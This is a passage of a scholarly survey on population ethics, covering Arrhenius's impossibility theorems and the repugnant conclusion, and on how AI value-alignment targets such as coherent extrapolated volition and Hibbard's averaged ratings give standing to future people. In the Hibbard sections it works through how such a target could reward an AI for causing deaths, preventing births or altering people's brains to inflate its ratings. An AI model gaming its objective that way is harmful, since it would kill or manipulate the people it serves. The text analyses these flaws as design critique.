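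The average view has the same fault. If ten people live at 10, adding ten more at 5 reduces the average to 7.5, while adding one person at −10 instead reduces it only to about 8.2. Ng's compromise also has this fault. Arrhenius starts with one person at 100 and sets *k* at 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, which is lower than the score of about 94 from adding one person at −1 instead.

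Theodore Sider proposed a different compromise, although he did not endorse it. He gave full weight to the best-off person, a weight of *k* to the next, *k*² to the one after that, and so on. People whose lives are bad are ranked separately, starting from the worst off. Adding a happy person never lowers the score, but the formula favours inequality. With *k* at 0.9, two people with welfare of 10 each score 19, while one at 15 and another at 4.8 score about 19.3, despite having less total welfare.

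### Arrhenius's four-condition theorem

It is tempting to conclude that someone simply needs to find a better formula. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that count strongly against this. One of the simplest uses four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- **Quality:** at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
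- **Inequality aversion:** however many people are at the top, if there are enough people at the bottom, it is at least as good for everyone to share any given level in between.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.

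No ranking can satisfy all four. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a short proof. Suppose, for example, that lives at 100 are excellent and lives at 3 or below are barely worth living.

1. Take the excellent population that quality guarantees. Say it consists of ten people at 100.
2. Raise these ten people to 101 and add 990 people at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse than the original population.
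3. Move all 1,000 people to 2. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the previous step, as long as there are enough people who gain.
4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.
5. By quality, the original ten people at 100 are at least as good as the 1,000 people at 3. They must then be better than the population in step 2. But dominance addition has already ruled this out.

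In step 3, ten people lose 99 units of welfare each and 990 people gain one unit each, so 990 newcomers are enough for a ranking by total welfare. A ranking that gave losses to the best-off 1,000 times as much weight would need 990,000 newcomers, but the argument would still work. Only a ranking on which no number of newcomers is enough can block this step.

Each view above violates at least one condition. The total view violates quality. The average view and Ng's compromise violate dominance addition, as does the critical-level view if its critical level is high enough to satisfy quality. Sider's formula violates inequality aversion. Treating all populations as equally good violates egalitarian dominance but satisfies the other three conditions.

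The proof allows for things other than welfare to matter. Arrhenius stresses that the conditions compare populations in cases where liberty, fairness and other values do not settle which is better, so the theorems apply to any moral theory that gives welfare some weight in such cases. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) points out that the theorems also apply to goals that a system learns from people, if the result is a complete ranking of outcomes.

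Critics have two obvious targets. One is step 3, where ten people fall from 101 to 2 so that many others can gain very little. Arrhenius replaces this fall with a series of small exchanges. In each, one of the best-off people drops slightly, and some number of the worst-off rise to that person's new level. Repeating these exchanges produces step 3, so if each is acceptable, step 3 is too. This requires a finite chain of slight differences between an excellent life and a poor one. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius finds this hard to deny, since one can keep shortening a life by a minute or adding a minor pain. Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have challenged this assumption. If some goods are worth more than any amount of lesser ones, losing the last trace of them might never be a slight loss. But it is hard to explain how one more minute of life, or one more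 mild pain, could make such an enormous difference.

The other target is dominance addition, which an egalitarian might reject on the grounds that adding a crowd of much poorer people makes a world worse even if everyone already there gains. Arrhenius answers with theorems that use a weaker condition, roughly that adding some large number of horrible lives is no better than adding any number of lives worth living. The weaker condition is hard to deny on its own, but someone who thinks that a crowd of poor but worthwhile lives can spoil an excellent world might still deny it, because the crowd can be any size while the number of horrible lives is fixed. Thomas also found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem, the one Arrhenius favours most. The corrected version has a slightly weaker conclusion, which Thomas thinks is not much less repugnant.

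### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, respond by giving up quality and accepting the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, among them Broome, Ng and Dean Spears, gave this option some support in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They do not endorse the conclusion, but they agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the wide range of principles leading to it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive.

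The signatories reached this agreement by different routes. Some distrust the intuition behind the word "repugnant", because people cannot picture billions of lives, may imagine themselves as members of the happier population, and may picture a life "barely worth living" as one that is actually bad. Difficulty with large numbers is probably not the whole explanation, since many people would also hesitate to rank 1,000 lives at a welfare of 0.2 above 10 lives at 10, and those numbers are easy to grasp. Misjudging the lives themselves seems a better explanation, since a welfare of 0.2 is abstract and people have to fill in the details.

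Another argument is that rival views have similar implications. Suppose a million people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 10 lives at 10 raises the average by about 0.0001, and adding 1,000 lives at 0.2 raises it by about 0.0002. So once past lives are counted, the larger group is also better on the average view, which is supposed to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

Zuber and colleagues also mention that the huge population may never be a realistic option, so theories that disagree about it could still recommend the same policies. This seems reasonable for climate policy, but it is less reassuring for a system that could create very large numbers of digital minds, because population size would then be one of its choices.

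Parfit's view moved somewhat closer to that of the signatories. In work published in 2017, he called it a mistake to reject strong arguments only because their conclusions are implausible.

People who accept the repugnant conclusion also face a harsher one, which Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion. On the total view, 10 people at welfare level 10 are a worse population than 10 people at −10 and 1,001 people at 0.2, since the totals are 100 and 100.2. Tiny benefits to a very large number of people outweigh the torment of ten others. Arrhenius's fifth theorem derives this conclusion from dominance addition, egalitarian dominance and two conditions about trade-offs. One allows a slight loss for a better-off person if enough worse-off people gain. The other allows a slight loss for one person if enough others rise from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones. A later theorem, in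 Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), replaces the quality condition with one close to avoiding the very repugnant conclusion, so that it also applies to people who accept the original one.

### Leaving some populations unranked

Another response is to deny that every pair of populations can be ranked. Perhaps ten excellent lives and 1,000 poor ones are incomparable. The proof above still holds, because it never assumes that all populations are comparable. Quality requires the excellent population to be at least as good as the poor one, which is false if the two are incomparable. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) proves another theorem without assuming that all populations are comparable.

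To escape, a defender of incomparability must also weaken quality to require only that the excellent population not be worse. A ranking can satisfy this weaker condition and the other three if it leaves the original ten people unranked against both the mixed population in step 2 and the 1,000 people in step 3. But this gives up the judgement that motivated quality, that the excellent population is at least as good. The defender also needs to justify leaving these populations unranked. Arrhenius finds it unclear why someone who ranks populations only by welfare, and can compare welfare between people, would refuse to compare a very happy population with a barely happy one.

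Late in his life, Parfit offered a reason that drew on the question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems greater, but they do not seem exactly equal either, because a slightly greater Bach would not clearly be greater than Einstein. Parfit called such things "imprecisely equally good". A can be imprecisely as good as B, and B as C, without A being imprecisely as good as C. At first he thought differences in population size caused the imprecision. After criticism from Arrhenius, he attributed it instead to a conflict between the quantity of welfare and the quality of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship.

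In one of Parfit's examples, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while the others rise from 95 to 99. This would ordinarily look like an improvement, but Parfit suggested that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal, because the quality of the best lives has fallen slightly. He admitted that this claim is implausible by itself, but he found it easier to believe than the repugnant conclusion. The claim blocks that conclusion by breaking the chain of small improvements that leads to it.

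Arrhenius replies that the people who rise from 95 to 99 may be gaining more of the best things than the others lose, in which case no values conflict. He also describes a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, which is barely worth living overall. A huge population of such people still has the best things in life, so Parfit's argument gives no reason against ranking it above the excellent population. An equally large population of drab lives, each with slightly higher welfare, is better still by egalitarian dominance. The repugnant conclusion therefore returns in the drab form that Parfit most wanted to avoid. The reply assumes that sixty wonderful years and twenty terrible ones can be combined into a single number, and someone who doubts this could resist it.

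One could also keep all four judgements and deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. This removes the contradiction, but in a cycle every available outcome is worse than some other. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then every act is wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, considers treating these cases as dilemmas, or as cases where morality gives no guidance, and finds neither satisfactory. He argues that similar paradoxes arise for theories about which acts are right, even if those theories do not rank outcomes. *Climate ethics and future generations*, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's report on a research programme that Arrhenius led, says that introducing uncertainty does not avoid the impossibility results either.

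### Views that require someone to be better off

Person-affecting views generalize Narveson's idea by holding that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On these views, if extra people gain nothing by coming into existence, a system would have no reason to create them to increase total welfare.

In the Institute for Futures Studies volume, Krister Bykvist argues that this requirement is too strong. Suppose a system can create either a million people with wonderful lives or a million different people with wretched ones, and nobody else is affected. If existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, neither outcome is better for anyone, so the person-affecting view cannot rank the wonderful lives above the wretched ones. It cannot even rank adding nobody above adding the wretched lives. Almost everyone thinks at least these two comparisons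 have clear answers.

One response is that a wretched life is worse for the person than never existing. This seems to imply that she would have been better off in a world that did not contain her, which sounds odd. Some philosophers reply that the comparison holds only in the world where she exists, because only that world contains someone for it to be about. Bykvist rejects this defence. Even if it works, it also allows a wonderful life to be better for a person than never existing. The view then implies that we have a reason to create happy people, unless its defenders add a separate argument for the asymmetry.

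Person-affecting views do not reliably avoid the repugnant conclusion either. As Zuber and colleagues point out, if the two populations contain entirely different people, a life at 0.2 may be the best life open to each member of the larger population. Such a view may then give no reason to prefer the ten people at 10. If some people exist whichever population the system creates, the choice would depend on their interests.

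## Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 to 2016: future beings count through the living

Given the impossibility results in population ethics, designers who build one ranking of populations into a powerful system could be making a permanent mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving the choice open. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he argued that a superintelligent system should act on humanity's shared volition, which would also settle how much future people matter and how many of them there should be. But the system would extrapolate and combine the volitions only of people alive when it starts, a group called the extrapolation base.

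### From individual wishes to a shared volition

Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were", and had matured further in one another's company. With better information, Fred would choose the box with the diamond instead of the empty one. The third condition covers people's wishes about their own wishes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others, and also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a calmer Fred would be horrified by the plan, his volition does not include it. Because nobody works out a morality alone, the last condition requires the system to model how people influence one another.

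Extrapolation may not give a clear answer even for one person. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself. An example of muddle is a person who would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, those wishes are clear, and few people strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. He also made it easier for the system to stop something than to start it. If people's distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the system should not fill people's lives with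 cheesecake, but it probably should stop them destroying the cheesecake they have. Where wishes do not converge, the system leaves the options open.

These rules would offer later generations some protection. In the nuclear waste example, a tenth of the living might block the cheap store if they objected strongly to the leak and everyone else only mildly preferred the savings. But Yudkowsky revised the rules before he published them, because he had come to think that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, and that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the whole process without compromise. He kept the rules as a suggestion for a pleasant world, and would put them in the starting design only if they did not hinder such rewriting.

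### A process that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls the proposal an "initial dynamic", a procedure the system runs first to find out what humanity would want it to run next. That could be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution or no AI system at all. The programmers therefore need a first version good enough to answer this question, even if they have made mistakes elsewhere.

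Membership of the base can change. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people now alive and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. People not yet born could gain standing the same way, but neither they nor the chimpanzees would have a vote on their own admission. The majority could also shrink the base, and Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

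Yudkowsky argued for a collective process rather than one that follows each individual's volition separately, because he wanted a first step that people could reverse. He said a collective process could later choose to hand control to individuals, whereas a process made of separate volitions would have no way to redesign itself. But if the base is restricted to the living, that restriction can be reversed only if the living, once extrapolated, want to reverse it.

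The first round might also bind everyone who comes later. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor system would have a bill of rights, and that humanity might impose it on every later system, even if people changed their minds. This could protect future beings from terrible treatment, but the first generation would have decided which protections they get.

### How later lives enter the target

Yudkowsky is also concerned with future lives. He grants that "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" might seem to matter far more than the six billion people living in 2004. But he says those six billion "carry the seed complexity" and that at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to them. If living and predicted people had equal votes, one trillion predicted people would leave the six billion with about 0.6 per cent of the total.

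The phrase about seed complexity combines two claims. One is the causal claim that later minds and values will develop from present ones, which have hundreds of separate drives that no short list of principles captures. That claim does little to show that only the living should have standing. Parents' values shape their children's, but few people conclude that only the parents' wishes count.

Yudkowsky's other claim, about method, is harder to answer. He thinks an extrapolation has to begin with a person as they are and proceed by steps that start from that person's own judgement. Someone who will be born in 2150 has no mind yet, so the system would have to predict that the person will exist and what their mind will be like before it could extrapolate anything.

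Detailed predictions might even create the beings they describe. Yudkowsky considers this danger for living people, saying that an accurate enough simulation of a person might be conscious. He suggests looking for statistical results, such as 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal. He also worries that banning conscious simulations could bias the results, including the answer to which simulations count as conscious.

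Future people still affect the target because the living may care about them and because the system looks for decisions that people will later regret. Yudkowsky had in mind practices like slavery, which seemed normal to many people at the time and monstrous to their descendants. If people would predictably be horrified later, the system should change its decision now. He was still working out how to do this without an endless loop, since the system's decisions affect the future it predicts.

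It is not obvious whose later horror at an outcome counts. The Arbital wiki's entry on coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky edited, says that if our descendants would want something different in a million years, we ought to take that into account. But it rejects asking the system what civilisation will think in a thousand years and adopting the answer. The system's own influence would affect the answer, and even without that influence, people might by then have altered their brains and drifted into empty bliss. These remarks are consistent if descendants' views serve as evidence of what the living would conclude with better reasoning, without giving descendants votes of their own.

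Evidence of this kind can reveal a mistake, but people's interests can conflict without anyone being mistaken. The people near the leaking waste store will object because the radiation is harming them, and they may have no new fact or argument. If the builders would still prefer the savings after long reflection, looking for their regrets will not reveal the problem, however much their descendants suffer.

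### A majority that permits torture

Yudkowsky gives a much worse example, in which only a fifth of humanity turns out to care about fairness once the system has extrapolated everyone. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other four-fifths from voting for their own torment, but they might let anyone with computing power use it as they please, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The only harm to anyone with a vote would be the distress of the fifth who object. Yudkowsky calls outcomes like this "a real possibility" under the proposal as he then understood it.

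The example shows that self-interest gives members of the base some protection, because even among selfish members, most would refuse rules that expose them to torture. Beings created afterwards are protected only if members care about them.

A determined minority might still block such a rule. Arbital relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain and can spend most of their limited influence on what they care about most. On this model, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from the cruelty. But suppose ten delegates have 100 points of influence each, and one spends all 100 on banning the creation of victims. The other nine can defeat the ban by spending a little over 11 points each. Arbital accepts that the minority could lose in this way if 90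 per cent of people would get enough satisfaction from absolute power over worlds of their own.

Bargaining can also reward people who want to do harm. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this flaw in the original version of the parliament, where a randomly chosen dictator takes over if the delegates reach no deal. Suppose 1 per cent of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other delegates, the expected value of no deal is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 per cent can demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. Delegates who care about beings that do not yet exist may face similar pressure, because someone who really wants to create victims can ask for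 concessions in return for holding back.

Yudkowsky rejected the obvious solution of writing a ban on torture into the code, because he thought programmers who fix the outcome are taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three of them would be wrong. This is a good reason for programmers to be modest about how living people should run their own lives, but a much weaker reason to leave out protections for beings who could be created and then tortured. If programmers leave out the ban, the decision passes to everyone except these beings, whom it would harm most.

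### A judge, a vote and a fallback

Yudkowsky preferred to rely on the power to stop the system rather than steer it ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). Before letting it act irrevocably, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a person with unusually broad sympathies who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He thought a sound theory might show that no judge was needed, but he did not want to trust the process blindly.

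If the answer was no, the programmers could try again with another reasonable definition of what humanity wants or a different base, such as an idealised human with a push towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits and look more like picking the future they wanted.

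A judge might reject a good future because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. Most opponents of slavery would still have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition on seeing that it led to this. A world where created minds are tortured should be easier to recognise as a disaster. But a judge who can answer only yes or no cannot ask for the same future without the torture, and may feel pressure to accept the torture if the alternative seems to be human extinction.

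Arbital later set out a more elaborate check, meant for people building a system who fear that most of humanity would accept slavery or cruelty towards artificial minds:

1. The system extrapolates everyone alive and works out a joint result.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the result. They cannot amend it.
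3. If they reject it, the system starts again from all living people, but drops any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject this one too, the system shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

The system also removes tactical thinking. It extrapolates everyone as if they were not worried about the coming vote, and the contributors judge whether the first result is tolerable without asking whether they would prefer the fallback. The exclusion in step 3 is somewhat fair, because someone who would have excluded others if they had the power is in a weak position to complain about being excluded.

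Future beings gain from the vote only if the contributors, a smaller group of living people, care about them. Step 3 looks more promising, but its effect depends on who counts as "other people". If only living humans count, a person who respects all of them but would happily let others torture created minds passes the test. If any being that can suffer counts, the part of the person that would allow the torture is excluded. This broader reading protects created beings more reliably, but it means the designers have already decided that those beings' welfare matters, whatever most living people think, so the fallback no longer counts them purely indirectly.

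### Why the base is people now alive

Arbital defends a base of existing humans by considering whether to include mammals, all intelligent beings in the universe, the dead, and living people who have no power to object. It does not separately consider people not yet born, although many of its reasons apply to them in some form.

Its first reason for leaving out mammals is that their welfare may matter less than some people think, and a base that includes them would make that mistake permanent. This doubt hardly applies to future people, since almost nobody thinks that a person born in 2150 will, once alive, matter less than someone alive now. It is less clear whether possible people should have votes before anyone knows if they will exist, and population ethics gives designers good reason to be unsure. But leaving them out can also be a mistake, and if the living make irreversible decisions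 before correcting it, adding future people later will be too late to affect those decisions.

Arbital also warns that extrapolated animals could have very strange wishes and outvote humanity. In its example, they choose a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals. This is a weak reason to leave out the next few generations of humans, who are unlikely to want anything so alien. Of the groups that might be added, Arbital considers dead humans the least likely to have alien volitions, and people born fifty years from now may be about as close to us as people who died fifty years ago. The case for exclusion is stronger for distant descendants who have redesigned themselves, and it may be decisive for digital minds, because whoever creates them can choose what they want and how many of them there are.

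The simplest argument for counting only the living directly is that they are an easy group to agree on. Arbital calls such a group a Schelling point, a solution people can settle on because it stands out to all of them. The living are countable, and the system cannot add to them before it starts. Future people have no such natural limit, so someone has to decide how many centuries to include and which of many possible populations to use.

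A commenter on Arbital finds the boundary less natural and lists alternatives, including equal weight for every creature whose wishes a system could extrapolate, weight according to present influence, and equal weight for every human who has ever lived. An imagined character with many children wants weight for "the people who would have existed in future generations". The commenter doubts that any of these options stands out enough to end the argument.

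The character's wording suggests a base made up of the people who would have lived if the system had never acted. The system could not manipulate this base, so creating extra minds would gain it no votes. But once its choices have changed who is born, it would be consulting people who never live instead of those who do.

Who counts as living also depends on when the system runs. Arbital advises against using coherent extrapolated volition for anyone's first advanced AI system, because the target is so complicated, and suggests that a more limited system should first deal with the immediate danger. If that took 20 years, at 100 million births a year, two billion people would join the base who would have been outside it at the start. They would be included because of the delay, not because of any change in their interests. A rule that includes everyone alive at the time is also easy to state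 and agree on if the system reapplies it each year, so simplicity alone does not favour fixing the base on the first day.

Arbital's most general argument is that if it is right to protect mammals, or even to give them a say, then extrapolated people, having thought it through, would decide to do so. If they would not, Arbital concludes that it was not right in the first place. The argument depends on Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, in which what is right is what a person would want after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks torturing a created mind would be wrong even if everyone approved has no reason to accept the conclusion.

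Even on Yudkowsky's theory, the argument is weaker for a group. He allows that different people's extrapolated volitions may disagree, and Arbital includes a fallback because a large majority might choose something that the minority would still reject after full reflection. Those who care about future beings would also have to use some of their influence to protect them, while those who don't care could use all of theirs for other things. Arbital describes this as fair between living people, but future beings have no influence of their own. Surveys of living people offer some evidence of how much concern future beings could count on, though extrapolation might increase or reduce it.

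### Young children, frozen patients and the unborn

Arbital's defence of including powerless people comes closest to a case for counting future generations. Arbital includes very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI in the base, even though they cannot support or oppose the project. It argues that "they'll actually be present in the future", so ignoring their wishes about that future would be inconsiderate. It adds that their relatives might take offence and that leaving them out would complicate the boundary.

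People who are not yet born fit the description "present in the future" even better. A child alive now might live for another 80 or 90 years. In 200 years, barring enormous advances in medicine, everyone alive will be someone who does not exist today. If being present in the future is a reason to give someone standing, that reason applies to the entire lives of people not yet born.

Dependence on the system's choices cannot be enough to exclude someone. Arbital also includes any cryonics patients whose minds are recoverable, people whose bodies or brains were frozen in the hope of later revival, and the system may well be the one to decide whether to revive them. So a defender could not justify excluding the unborn person just by saying that they may never exist, while the child will be there whatever the system does.

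Unlike an unborn person, a frozen patient has a mind from which the extrapolation can begin. Infants make this difference less clear. Yudkowsky observes that nothing in a six-month-old's mind amounts to a wish to become a human adult; that expectation comes from its genes and its parents. A system that extended the infant's present wishes might turn the child into something very strange. He expects that most people, under extrapolation, would want infants to grow up as humans first. So an infant's place in the base depends heavily on what others think it should become. An unborn child's place would depend on that almost entirely. For a child conceived next month, this is a difference of degree, but the difference is much larger for a digital mind that someone might design in any of a million ways.

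### Whose cooperation the project needs

Another defense of the base makes no claim about who matters. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a blog post about Ronen Bar's idea that AI should serve more than human values, argues that people confuse morality with bargaining. Living humans are in the base because they can build the system, permit it or fight over it. Each would rather it served their own values alone, but they might settle for equal shares. Animals have no share because nobody needs their agreement, and anyone who cares about animals can use their own share to protect them. The same argument applies to the unborn, who cannot protest or withdraw their support.

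Arbital gives reasons of this kind throughout: mammals are not sponsoring the project, beings elsewhere in the universe are not here to object, and the dead cannot object. The argument deserves some weight, because a fight over who controls the first superintelligent system could destroy the future for everyone, including people not yet born. If limiting the base to living people prevents that fight, future people may do better than they would if they were included in a base nobody could agree on.

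But choosing people for their cooperation would not produce Arbital's base. Infants and isolated tribes contribute no more to the project than the unborn do, and Arbital includes them mainly out of consideration. If influence depended only on whose support the project needs, researchers, investors and governments should get far more than a farmer who has never heard of it. The commenter on Arbital makes nearly this point: preventing defection would normally mean giving people enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, but equal shares drastically reduce the influence of almost everyone who could stop the project. Equality among the living therefore seems to need a principle of fairness as well, and limiting that principle to people who already exist needs a justification.

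Arbital also departs from pure bargaining when it discusses the selfish majority. It considers whether fairness to that majority can justify giving them control, and responds by raising the question of fairness to "the artificial people who are being hurt". Those people have no support to offer, and many of them do not exist yet. If their treatment is a reason to overrule 90 per cent of humanity, it could also have been a reason to count them directly from the start. Moret makes the same objection through a comparison with a target based on a single chief executive, since an arrangement can suit everyone with bargaining power and still treat the rest badly.

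An agreement among the living could give later people standing if enough of the living insisted on it. Parents, for example, might refuse to support a system in which their future grandchildren would never have a say. This would help future people who already have someone to speak for them, but it would offer much less to a digital mind that someone might create in 500 years, because few people alive now would withhold their support on its behalf.

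## Formal targets and the choice of who has standing, 2012 to 2020

Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition in words and left most of the calculation open. In 2012 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a target that he wrote as an equation. The equation explicitly lists the people with standing, so anyone can calculate how adding or removing a person changes what the system tries to bring about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) considers how births, deaths and changing values would affect the target.

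### An average of people's ratings

Hibbard divides the work between two systems. The first observes people and learns a model of society detailed enough to simulate each of them, but it does not act on the world beyond reporting the model. The second uses the model to choose actions. To evaluate a possible future, it asks the simulated version of each person on a list *D* to rate that future between 0 and 1, and it takes the mean:

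$$U(\text{future})=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d(\text{future})$$

*u_d* is person *d*'s rating and |*D*| is the number of people on the list. The designers can compile this list when they create the second system. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children. Hibbard compares the common scale to "one person, one vote". Someone who rates every future at 0.9 has no more influence than someone who rates every future at 0.2, because only differences between futures affect the system's choices.

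In the simplest version, people's future selves rate each possible future. Hibbard saw that the system could exploit this by altering people, for instance through brain surgery that left them pleased with everything. He therefore uses the ratings of people as they are now. A simulated present-day person explores a detailed simulation of the later world and then rates it, so nothing the system later does to people can change the standards behind the ratings.

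In the nuclear waste example, people now living would look around the valley after the leak instead of answering an abstract question about later generations. This might make them care more about the victims. But the victims are not on the list, so at this stage they count only through the concern of people now living.

### How a death changes the average

Suppose three people rate a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.6. Without the third person, the mean would be 0.85, so a system whose forecasts leave dead people out of the mean has a strong incentive to cause that person's death. Hibbard considers two ways to avoid this, both of which give dead people a rating of 0 in the system's forecasts.

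| Treatment of the third person's death | Score if they live | Forecast score if they die |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them in the forecast | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Drop them only after they have died | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Keep them on the list at 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

If the system drops people only after they have died, the third person is still on the list when the system chooses what to do, so killing them would lower the forecast score. The mean rises to 0.85 once the list changes, but too late to influence the choice. Hibbard still objects that the method is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. The same world, with the same person dead, is worth 0.57 the day before the list changes and 0.85 the day after.

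He prefers to keep dead people on the list permanently, with a rating of 0. This doesn't change how the system ranks futures for the survivors, because the dead add zero to every future and the number of people on the list stays the same.

But a rating of 0 protects contented people much better than unhappy ones. The third person's death lowers the total by only 0.1. If that death freed resources that raised the other two ratings to 0.96 and 0.86, the mean would rise from 0.6 to about 0.607, and the system would again favour the death.

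Another of Hibbard's proposals helps here, although he introduced it to give more help to people with low ratings. He passes each rating through a function that rises steeply at first and then more gently, such as 1.5*u* − 0.5*u*², and averages the results. With that function, the third person's death counts as a loss of 0.145, while the other two gain only about 0.074 between them, so the system leaves the third person alone. Enough small gains could still outweigh the loss.

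Hibbard also considered maximising the lowest rating, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Death causes more trouble for this rule. If the system keeps the dead on the list at 0, the lowest rating is 0 in every future, and the rule cannot rank good futures above bad ones. If the system drops the dead from the list, killing the third person raises the lowest rating from 0.1 to 0.8.

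### How a birth changes the average

When Hibbard's system evaluates a future, it counts only people alive now. His reason is that a system that also counted people born later could create people who are easy to please. If it created a million people who rated their world 0.99, the mean rating would be just under 0.99 even if the ratings of the original three people all fell to 0.

Counting expected births would also discourage creating people with ordinary lives. If the three people above have a child whose rating would be 0.5, the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.575. The system then has a reason to prevent the birth, even if the child would be glad to be alive and nobody else would be worse off. The average view in population ethics has the same fault.

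Adding the ratings instead of averaging them would not solve this. The total would rise from 1.8 to 2.3 with the child, but it would also rise if the child's rating were 0.01. The scale has no negative numbers, so adding a life can never lower the total, however wretched that life is. With a fixed list, the sum and the mean always rank futures in the same order, so designers could easily overlook how much the choice between them matters once the list can grow.

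Expected births would also interact badly with the rule for deaths. If 97 of the 100 people on a list are dead and count as zero, and the other three have ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean is 0.018, so adding a newborn at 0.1 would raise it. After enough deaths, a system that at first discouraged all but above-average lives would favour creating almost anyone.

Hibbard's protection against manipulation cannot cover people who do not yet exist, because it works by asking people as they are today. Future people could give ratings only later, after the system had helped to shape them. Leaving them off the list avoids this problem, but then nobody rates the future on their behalf until they are born.

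### Why the list has to change

If the list never changed, the survivors would gain influence as other members died, until the system served only the last survivor. After that person died, every future would score 0 and the list would be useless.

Hibbard also expects the members' values to go out of date as people become richer, better educated and more intelligent. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems went on serving the old values, just as few people today would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world. He therefore has the system relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and suggests updating the list of members as well, which would give new people standing once they exist.

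A system that maximises a fixed target would not normally choose to change that target, because a future in which it serves different ratings is likely to be worse by today's ratings. Hibbard makes the update part of the system's definition, so that it happens whether or not the current target favours it. His planning equations still evaluate all later decisions by today's ratings, as if no update were coming. Because the system does not foresee the update, it has no reason to prevent the births of people who will disagree with those on the current list. But it may also begin long projects that the people on the next list will want to abandon.

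Hibbard suggests that a consensus of the current members could decide who counts as human and joins the list. He wants this to cover beings "created by novel means" who deserve to have their values represented. One member can keep a newcomer out if consensus means unanimity, but if it means a majority, a majority could presumably also stop recognising some of the existing members. Either way, the designers choose the first members, who have great influence over who joins next.

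### Three decisions designers cannot avoid

In a paper on social choice, published online in 2017 and in print in 2020, Baum argues that before a system can combine anyone's views, its designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum uses this argument to test three reasons for basing a target on society's views instead of on an ethical theory that the designers pick.

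The first reason, a procedural one, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This seems to favour including future generations, whom a powerful system will affect enormously, but they cannot take part. The second reason is that designers would rather not make ethical decisions at all. Baum thinks this reason fails outright, because designers have to make the three decisions anyway. The last reason is that crowds are wise. But to tell whether a crowd has reached a better answer, someone needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd.

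Baum cites the economist Stephen Marglin, who wrote in 1963 that he took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Baum considers it dangerous to apply this principle to an AI system. People tend to value future generations less than their own, so he expects a system to give later people little consideration unless its designers grant them standing at the outset. The living might use up resources and pollute the planet, leaving their descendants to cope with the damage.

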